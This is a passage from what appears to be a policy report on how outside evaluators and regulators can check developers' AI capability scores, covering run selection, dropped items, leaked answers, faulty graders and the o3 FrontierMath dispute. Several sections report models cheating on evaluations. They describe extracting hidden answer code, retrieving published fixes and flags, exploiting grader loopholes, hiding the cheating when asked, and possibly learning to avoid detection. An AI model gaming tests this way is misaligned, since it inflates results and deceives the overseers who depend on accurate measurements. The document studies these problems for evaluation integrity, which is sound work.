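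The outsider also has to fix the elicitation budget in advance, including staff hours, the number of set-ups and the amount of computing. Otherwise they could keep trying set-ups until the scores agree and then stop. They should use the whole budget even if an early set-up reaches the developer's score, since on a dangerous-capability test the model may be able to do better than either side has found. The budget could match the effort the developer reports, or the skill and computing of a particular kind of attacker, since AISI notes that malicious users differ in both.

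It helps if the people doing the tuning don't know the developer's results for the held-out items. A colleague or third party can keep those results from them until the set-up is final. The report can give the scores from before and after tuning, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came from tuning.

None of this rules out ordinary debugging. The International Network advises an early comparison with the developer's scores, using only the exploratory items. A comparison on five items or fewer will catch a broken tool but leaves little room to tune towards a particular score.

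Tuning towards a known score is harmless when that score isn't the one in dispute. METR recommends first trying the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the result is reasonable. An outsider could adjust the pipeline until it reproduces the accepted score of an older public model, then freeze it before testing the new one. But a scaffold that suits the older model may lack something the new one depends on, as ARC Prize's standard scaffold did. The outsider therefore still needs to reserve part of the elicitation budget for the new model.

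## Checking whether the original result was inflated

If the outsider has tested the right model, with prompts and tools as good as the developer's, and still gets a lower score, the original may have been too high. This can happen in four main ways, none of which requires bad intent.

| Cause | How it can happen innocently | Will a rerun score lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of several runs | A team repeats its low-scoring runs because it suspects a bug | Usually |
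| Leaving out items or failed runs | Machines crash partway through long tasks | Only if the outsider counts what the developer left out |
| Leaked answers | Solutions are on the public web or in the training data | Only if the outsider blocks access to them or writes new items |
| Faulty graders or tasks | The grader accepts an incomplete solution | Only if the outsider repairs the grader |

Because an exact re-execution can copy the inflation too, some of the checks below are worth doing even when the two scores match.

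### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer runs a test five times under identical conditions and publishes the highest score. If single-run scores follow a bell curve, the highest of *k* scores falls below a value *z* with probability Φ(*z*)^*k*, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single score does. For *k* = 5, the highest score averages 1.16 standard deviations above the true score. On a 20-item test where the model has an even chance of solving each item, the standard deviation of a single run's score is √(0.25/20), or 11.2 percentage points, so the published score will be about 13 points too high on average.

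| Runs made | Average excess of the best run, in standard deviations | 20 coin-flip items | 500 items, standard deviation 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 2.3 points |

On the 20-item test, a single rerun will score lower than the best of five runs 78% of the time and higher only 12% of the time. But the gap is rarely big enough to count as a discrepancy. Two single runs must differ by at least seven items to fall outside the 95% margin, and the best of five beats the rerun by that much only 7% of the time. Even an outsider who ran the test enough times to eliminate their own noise would find a discrepancy only 10% of the time.

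A developer that ran the evaluation several times may have reported only its best score, so the outsider has to ask how many runs it made. A full run log lists every run with its date, settings and score, including runs stopped early. Token usage records give a rough check on whether the log is complete. If the log shows five comparable runs, the outsider can compare averages, which removes the inflation from reporting only the best run.

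Without a log, the outsider can still calculate how many unreported runs would explain the gap. On the 20-item test, the best of four runs is about 11 points too high on average, so reporting only the best run could explain a gap of that size. A gap of 34 points would take hundreds of runs. On the 500-item test, choosing the best of hundreds of runs would add less than 5 points, so selection alone can't plausibly explain a 10-point gap.

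Selection can also be unintentional. A team might assume something broke whenever the 20-item test scores below 50%, rerun it once, and report the second score. This would raise the reported score by 4.4 points on average. Rerunning high-scoring runs just as readily would remove the bias.

Developers can also inflate a result by testing several versions of a model and choosing the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, write that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete head to head, then released the best. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), choosing the best of ten variants adds about 100 points to a model's rating in a simulation of Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes.

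Similar variants inflate the score less, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. In Yang and Chen's model, if the variants are equally good and their scores have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The developer's best variant may also be better than the others, in which case part of its lead will persist in a rerun.

Choosing the best setting can also inflate a result. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra carries the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Higher effort often improves results, but when several effort levels are about equally good, the highest score is partly due to luck. A draft of the post gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's scores in the adapted scaffold at maximum and high effort, respectively.

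The post also changed after publication. The score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese account of Fortune's reporting. The higher score came from an effort level that business customers couldn't use, and OpenAI was considering restoring the lower score. An outsider should ask which effort level produced each score, then run the test several times at that level.

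### Missing items and discarded runs

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of those 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Dropping items can change the score much more on a short test. If a model solves 12 of 20 items and the tester drops four failures because the machine crashed, the score rises from 60% to 75%. Even if the crashes were real, dropping them may remove more of the harder items, because harder items tend to take longer and longer attempts have more time to crash. The outsider should ask for a result for every item, with a reason for any that is missing, and calculate the same kind of range.

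How a tester treats rule-breaking can matter even more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The same set of runs gave three very different estimates:

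| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts such runs as failures. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the 95% interval for the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

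### Answers within the model's reach

An agent with internet access can sometimes look up the answer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs for such cases and found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times, and o3 once, by using published flags or walkthroughs. The test environment can also expose the answer. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

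The best measurement of how much looking up known answers inflates scores comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software problems that people have since fixed. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's saved history, instead of working it out.

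Cursor then deleted the history and blocked internet access, except for installing software packages, and ran the test again:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, highest effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Opus's score dropped much less than one would expect from the 63%. If every retrieved fix counted as a failure, its score would be about 32%. It scored 73% when it couldn't retrieve fixes, so it could evidently solve many of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. The sealed score may be a little low, because the model also lost access to ordinary documentation.

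Cursor ran this study itself and has a competing benchmark built from private code, but its own model lost more points in the audit than any other. Part of the leak also had an innocent explanation, because Cursor was using old copies of the test environments, made before the benchmark's maintainers removed the project history.

An environment that gave one model an accurate score may inflate the next model's score. Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point when Cursor sealed the test environment. An outsider who checks the pipeline on an older model could conclude that it has no leaks, when that model didn't look for them.

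Estimates of how often models cheat on hacking tests vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling them not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. The models and set-ups differed between the two studies, so an outsider can't assume a typical rate and has to look at the transcripts.

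Cheating by models may be declining. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR cautions that if future models show less visible misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Reading the successes

The outsider looks for inflation by reading the developer's successes and checking how the model reached each answer, whereas they look for weak elicitation by reading the failures. A 20-item test with one trial per item has at most 20 successes, so they can read them all.

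Checking a longer test requires a sample of its transcripts. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation and a human reader spots 80% of the violations they see, each transcript has a 4% chance of producing a detection. The chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is then 0.96^*n*, which falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) recommends this number for human readers and about 120 for an automated scanner, which it assumes will catch only half of the violations. The scanners in the paper found some flaws that people would probably have missed, but overlooked others.

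CAISI found that AI reviewers were much more reliable when they could compare the model's solution with the intended one. It also combines the verdicts of several reviewers, and advises starting with a reviewer that flags every success that differs from the intended solution, then having people check the flags. The model's own account is weaker evidence. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses "cheating" for any action outside the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive.

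Finding that a model opened a file with the answer isn't enough to show that the score is wrong. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require evidence of three things: the answer was available, the model used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. They then measure the inflation as

score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

For the second score, the outsider can fix the leak and rerun the test. Rerunning every item is best, because if only the suspicious successes were rerun, some could fail by chance and make the original score look inflated.

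Some developers do these checks themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the models' developer removed leaked project history from the tests that contained it, used an AI judge to look for cheating in all the runs, and followed up with a manual review, which found no significant cheating. An outsider can ask for the same run records and check a sample.

### Answers learned in training

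If a model saw the answers during training, sealing the environment won't help, and the transcripts may look normal. A rerun on the same items will reproduce the inflated score. To detect this, the outsider needs items the model can't have seen.

The new items have to be as hard as the old ones. One way to check is to run both sets on models trained before either set existed. If those models do equally well on both but the new model does much worse on the new items, leaked answers are the likely cause.

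Comparing the original score with a score on fresh items is noisy. If the developer's test has 40 items and the model solves about half, the original score has a standard error of about 8 points, because the items are a sample and each was tried only once. Even an unlimited supply of fresh items wouldn't give the outsider an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point drop. For a 30-point drop, about 50 fresh items would be enough. So on short tests, fresh items mainly detect severe leakage, unless the outsider can use other models' results to correct for each item's difficulty.

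### Tasks that reward wrong solutions

On CVE-Bench, the model has to attack a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability. One task's goal was to make the server unresponsive. GPT-4o did this by flooding it with random data, and the grader counted this as a success even though the model had never used the vulnerability. CAISI found several tasks with loopholes like this, and more than one model had exploited some of them.

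Faulty tasks can make scores too low as well as too high. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, using AI agents and five software engineers per flagged task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but most of the faults make the test harder. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the instructions, and some instructions mislead the model. The only fault that clearly lets wrong solutions pass is a test that checks too little. The AI agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

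The 30% figure also makes Opus 4.8's score in Cursor's open environment look suspicious. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. To reach 87.1%, it would also have to pass more than half of the broken tasks. Weak tests and good guesses could account for some of those passes, but successes on tasks with unstated requirements are worth checking for leaked answers.

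The outsider can check the grader without new trials by running the developer's successful solutions through extra tests that the model never saw. If the outsider repairs the grader, they should use the repaired version to regrade both sides' transcripts, including the failures, since some of those may have been correct.

### Which items the rerun lost

Results on individual items can help show whether a score was inflated by reporting the best run or by leaked answers. Suppose a test includes 20 items that the model solves half the time, and the developer's best of five runs solved 13 of them. A rerun will on average lose six or seven of those 13 and gain three or four of the other seven. The score falls by about three items, with the losses and gains scattered over the whole test. If leaked answers caused the same drop, and the model's results are otherwise stable, a sealed rerun will lose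 three items with public solutions and gain none.

Three items are too few for a statistical test, so the pattern only suggests where to look. Repeated trials make the pattern clearer. If the model solved an item in all ten of the developer's trials and in none of the outsider's ten, selection among runs can't explain the difference. The outsider should read the original transcripts for that item first.

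### Whether a developer would overstate a danger

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can delay a model's release, which is a fair reason not to suspect developers of deliberately inflating it. But scores can still be inflated by accident. The flag in CAISI's configuration file and the loopholes in CVE-Bench could both raise a model's score on a hacking test, though nobody gained from either.

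Some of these scores are also good advertising. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench next to the model's results in mathematics and computer use.

A developer may report the highest score out of caution, because it wants to know the most a model could do. That is reasonable if the developer discloses this and the number of runs, but anyone rerunning the evaluation shouldn't expect an average run to match that score.

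The likely cause of any inflation therefore depends on how the developer used the result. If the score appeared only in a safety report, the outsider should start by checking the transcripts of successful attempts for leaks and loopholes. If it also appeared in a launch post, they should ask for the run log at the same time.

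## What a regulator should infer and do

The checks on the model, the elicitation and the original result may conflict or be inconclusive. The regulator then has to judge how likely each explanation is, and often has to act before anyone is sure.

### Weighing the explanations

The outsider first applies the registered rule. If the verdict is a match or inconclusive, there is no established gap to explain. If it is a discrepancy, the regulator can use Bayes' rule to combine the findings. The regulator gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely each finding would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

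The percentages below are rough judgements, and a regulator should write down its own before seeing any findings. Each cell is for a separate question, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Finding | If elicitation was weaker | If the model was different | If the original was inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identity test flags the rerun's model | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| The developer's scaffold closes most of the gap | 80% | 10% | 20% |
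| Safety filters refused most of the items the rerun lost | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| The run log shows that the developer published its best run | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| In the original, the model looked up answers to many of the lost items | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The 10% entries in the first row allow for false alarms, and the 70% entry would be much lower for a slight change such as 8-bit compression. In the second row, the developer's scaffold may close the gap even if the original result was inflated, because it may restore the internet access that let the model find the answers.

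There is little evidence for choosing the starting probabilities. Only 8 of the 40 technical reports on open-weight models in *The novelty exposed* (2026) include any third-party evaluation. None of the eight published science scores that Epoch AI checked differed significantly from its reruns, so large overstatements are probably not the norm on such tests. But by the Wilson interval, zero out of eight is compatible with a true rate of significant differences of almost one in three, and it doesn't show what causes a gap when there is one.

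Suppose a developer reports 60% on a 40-item hacking test and the outsider gets 35%, with ten trials per item on each side. Chance could account for about 7 points at most, so the gap of 25 is a discrepancy at a tolerance of 10. Developers gain little by exaggerating a danger, so the regulator starts with 60% for weaker elicitation and 20% for each of the others. Three findings then come in:

| Finding | Weaker elicitation | Different model | Inflated original |
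|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The identity test flags nothing | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| The developer's scaffold raises the rerun only to 38% | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| In the original, the model looked up answers to many lost items | 7% | 3% | 90% |

For the first finding, the regulator multiplies the starting probability of each explanation (60%, 20% and 20%) by the chance of no flag under that explanation (90%, 30% and 90%), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The regulator does the same for the second finding, whose chances under the three explanations are 20%, 90% and 80%.

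A regulator who started at 90% for weaker elicitation and 5% for each of the other two would end at 67% for inflation, so the starting point still matters after three findings. If the original transcripts had been clean, the first regulator would have ended at 45%, 23% and 32%, and would need another check.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the findings are independent under any given explanation. An identity flag and many refusals may both come from the same safety filter, and counting both at full weight would exaggerate the case for a different model. The method also assumes a single cause, which proved wrong in the best-known dispute of this kind.

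### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every model then available solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, found that the released model solved about 10%. It published this result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

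Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results. If both sides tried each problem once, the gap is about four standard errors, even after allowing for uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why its result differed from OpenAI's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, it may have used more computing per problem, and it ran 180 problems from an earlier release while Epoch AI ran 290 from a later one. A fourth possible reason is that the model had changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview it had shown in December, and that the public version did not offer the preview's level of computing.

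OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, as Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's rerun matched the lower score. Glazer didn't know exactly what the higher scores meant, but suggested some combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting over several answers. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the tester drew them out is really a claim about a test configuration.

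The change of problems could have caused much of the gap, but probably not all of it, and only if the new problems were far harder for o3. If the later set of 290 kept all 180 older problems, a model that solved 45 of those (25%) would score at least 15.5% on the later set, even if it failed every new problem. If the 45 included the ten problems that Epoch AI later made public and removed from the set, the minimum would be 12%.

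The best evidence about the model comes from another test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the preview and public versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The preview had scored 76% with low compute and 88% with the compute limits lifted. The public version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The tester and test were the same, so the model and its compute must account for most of the drop. Training may have contributed, since the preview had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and the public version had not trained on it directly.

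A leak was also possible on FrontierMath. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. That set was still unfinished when Epoch AI published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Glazer did have the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, in which the model worked at great length and often caught its own mistakes. That looks more like heavy computing than memorized answers, though it is evidence about o3-mini, the smaller model.

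Most of the missing evidence would have been cheap to collect:

| Possible cause | What would have tested it |
|---|---|
| Different problems | OpenAI's result for each problem, so that both sides could compare scores on the ones they shared |
| Different model | The preview and the public model in one scaffold, with equal computing |
| More computing | The public model's score at several token limits |
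| Better scaffold | The public model in OpenAI's scaffold, run by Epoch AI |
| Leaked solutions | The preview's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen |

Based on what is known, the main cause of the gap is probably that the original result came from a different model using much more computing power. The 25% may have been a sound measurement of the preview, but it was a bad guide to the performance of the model customers could use four months later.

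Later work on FrontierMath doesn't settle the question. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The corrections raised scores and left rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both o3 scores were therefore probably too low, but the errors would explain the gap between them only if they were more common in the later set. A check for leaks using a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was also inconclusive. The model solved 52% of the main-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* calls this difference statistically insignificant. With so few held-out problems, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points.

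### Why a lower rerun doesn't make a model safer

If the disputed score had measured hacking instead of mathematics, the 25% would have mattered more than the 10%. It would have shown what the preview could do with enough computing power, and someone who stole the model could have used it the same way. Even one genuine success proves that a model can do a task, and a failure elsewhere doesn't disprove it, because the tester may not have found the right method.

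According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the testing procedure produces a false success. A run of failures hardly changes the odds if even a capable model would rarely succeed under the test conditions.

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model can break into a certain kind of server at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The developer then reports a success, and a second success follows in the same set-up. With an ε of 5%, the odds rise to 20 to 9, or 69%. Now the outsider runs ten trials and all fail. The effect depends on how often a capable model would have succeeded in the outsider's set-up:

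| Outsider's set-up | A capable model's success rate per trial | Chance that it fails all ten | Probability of the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak general-purpose scaffold | 2% | 82% | 65% |
| Developer's scaffold, with known shortcuts blocked | 30% | 3% | 6% |

The failures in the first row provide almost no reassurance, while those in the second row are strong evidence that the earlier successes were misleading. A lower score on a rerun can therefore count against a high original score, but only if the outside evaluator matched the developer's elicitation.

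A regulator can also learn more from a failure to find harmful answers when the question is how often a model gives them. Kaur compares a model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully with one that does so for 0.5%. The second is almost 14 times as likely to give no harmful answers on 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. A regulator can learn a lot from a clean rerun when checking whether a model often helps with common scams, but not much when the worry is a rare catastrophic ability.

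The main objection to relying on the higher score is that a success gained by a shortcut may not show the ability being tested. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of FrontierMath's hardest problems after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI allows models to search the literature, so the solution was valid, but it is weaker evidence of original mathematical ability than the author intended.

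For a dangerous capability, the useful question is whether a real attacker could take the same shortcut:

| How the model succeeded | Could an attacker do the same? | What the success shows |
|---|---|---|
| It found the contest's flag on a public website | No, because a real target has no published flag | Nothing about hacking |
| It followed a published walkthrough of a known vulnerability | Yes, on systems that nobody has patched | It can carry out known attacks, but perhaps not find new ones |
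| It crashed the server by a method the task's author hadn't planned | Often | It can disrupt such a server, even without exploiting the intended flaw |

The objection therefore removes some successes and narrows the meaning of others, but it doesn't justify replacing the developer's score with the outsider's. If the developer reports 24 successes out of 40 and 10 of them came from published flags, the regulator still has to explain the other 14, whatever the rerun's total was.

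A valid success on a test also doesn't establish that a model is dangerous in the real world. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds and adding safety margins. This is sound for the tested skill once shortcuts have been ruled out. But for chemical and biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether evaluations under- or overestimate the risk, partly because they rarely cover the whole process of making a weapon. A high score on laboratory questions is a good reason for precautions, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

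### When the rerun scores higher

On a dangerous-capability test, a rerun that scores higher than the original is more urgent than one that scores lower. It suggests that the developer understated what the model can do and may have released it with too few safeguards. Higher reruns generally get less attention because nobody seems to have exaggerated.

More computing is one ordinary reason a rerun can score higher than the original. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes a GPT-5 run that scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem. With ten times that limit, the model scored 29%. It had exceeded the original limit on only 3% of problems, so the limit accounts for at most 3 of the 4 percentage points.

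Chance could explain the rest of the rise, or even all of it. Over 32 runs with the higher limit, GPT-5 solved an average of 85 of the 290 problems in a single run and 101 in at least one of two runs. A second run therefore added an average of 16 problems, which makes the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) 16/290, or 0.055. The formula for reruns on identical items then gives a range of about 3.8 points in either direction for 95% of differences between two such runs.

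The outsider has to check a score higher than the original for the same faults as any other score, including leaked answers and picking the best of several runs. If the extra successes are genuine, the regulator should use the higher score from then on, even if the developer did nothing wrong.

### When the totals match but the items don't

When two runs reach the same total by solving different problems, the difference is often harmless. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in a web app and six in Epoch AI's own scaffold (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Together the two runs solved eight, so they shared four and each solved two that the other didn't. In the GPT-5 runs on 290 problems, each run in a pair solves about 16 that the other doesn't, so an honest pair should disagree on about 32.

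Two errors can also cancel and leave the totals equal. Suppose a developer reports 16 out of 40, but the model looked up six of those answers. The outsider blocks the internet but allows more tokens, and the model solves the ten items it had solved without looking up the answers, plus six harder ones. Both scores are 40%. The original score overstated what the model achieved in that set-up by 15 percentage points, and the set-up's lower token limit hid another 15 points of ability. McNemar's test would show no difference, because there are six losses and six gains, but the number of changed items can reveal the problem. If repeated trials suggest that about four items should change and 12 do, the outsider should read the transcripts for all 12.

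Missing answers can produce a false match too. At high effort, the public o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 puzzles and got 82% of them right. That falls between the preview's two scores, so a careless tester could have reported a match with the December result. ARC Prize excluded the run from its leaderboard because too few answers came back. The 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest, since the answers that came back sooner were more often right. The model's score on the full set could have been anything from 30%, counting every missing answer as a failure, to 93%, counting every one as correct.

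For a risk assessment, the regulator should list every item that the model genuinely solved in either run. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run and eight across the two, and the eight are a better indication of what it can solve. But eight out of 48 is a pass@2 score, which counts problems solved in at least one of two attempts, so the regulator can't compare it with a threshold set for single trials.

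### Matching the response to the verdict

| Result | What to do | Which score to use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Match in total and items | Accept it, after reading a sample of the successes | Either |
| Match in total only | Compare item results and read the transcripts for changed items | All genuine successes from both runs |
| Inconclusive | Add trials, on the developer's side too if its run was small | The higher |
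| Lower rerun, cause unknown | Ask for run logs, transcripts and settings | The higher |
| Lower rerun, probably weaker elicitation | Run the test jointly with the developer | The original |
| Lower rerun, probably a different model | Repeat with the right version, and find out which version the public gets | Each score for its own version |
| Lower rerun, probably an inflated original | Correct the original and rerun it with the fault repaired | The original without the invalid successes |
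| Higher rerun | Check the new successes, then review the safeguards | The higher |

The last column is for dangerous-capability tests. For a commercial benchmark, there is no safety reason to prefer the higher score, and the score measured on the version for sale is more useful to customers.

A joint run lets the developer use its own scaffold without handing it over, while the outsider keeps control of the grading. For example, Epoch AI's FrontierMath data include 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted and Epoch AI graded. To keep the developer from selecting favorable runs, the two sides should agree on the number of runs in advance, and the outsider should receive the output of every run.

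In the European Union, the Commission can ask for logs during the structured dialogue. It can also restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. To use them, the Commission must make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage. A gap between two scores is unlikely to be enough to meet these conditions by itself. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations of the two companies, which could open as early as December 2026, concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not disputed scores.

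If the European Commission reaches preliminary findings in proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer them. The answer must be correct, complete and not misleading, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on false information. It can therefore accept a plausible explanation and still revisit the case if that explanation turns out to be false.

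### A false accusation against a missed danger

Taking precautions and accusing a developer are separate decisions, and they need different amounts of evidence. If a needless action costs *A* and a needed action left undone costs *B*, acting is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds

*A*/(*A* + *B*)

Suppose the hacking example has a 50% threshold for extra safeguards, which the developer's score of 60% exceeds and the outsider's 35% doesn't. If missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as a few weeks of unnecessary safeguards, precautions make sense when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. Before any checks, the regulator gives the two explanations under which the original score is sound a combined probability of 80%. After all three findings, that probability is still 10%, which is above 5%, so the safeguards should stay until a rerun with the developer's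 scaffold in a sealed environment shows that the model falls below the threshold.

With a public accusation, by contrast, being wrong does more harm than waiting. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as delaying a true one to gather more evidence, the regulator needs to be at least 90% confident before making it. Confidence in the example barely reaches 90%, and only for the claim that the score was too high. The evidence for intent is far weaker, because a model can look up answers without anyone at the company knowing.

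Outsiders make mistakes too. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high effort in its 32 runs, but a bug in its own system ran it at medium. In July 2025 it published a score of 2% for Grok 4 on the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems. Eight of the attempts had hit connection errors, and most of those were counted as wrong. If the model had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Epoch AI disclosed both problems, but a regulator that published only the raw numbers could have wrongly accused a developer because of connection errors.

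Wrong accusations also affect what developers report later. If a company is punished because an outsider couldn't reproduce a worrying score it published in good faith, it has a reason to test less thoroughly next time. Until the regulator knows why the scores differ, it can publish both with their settings and call the difference unexplained.
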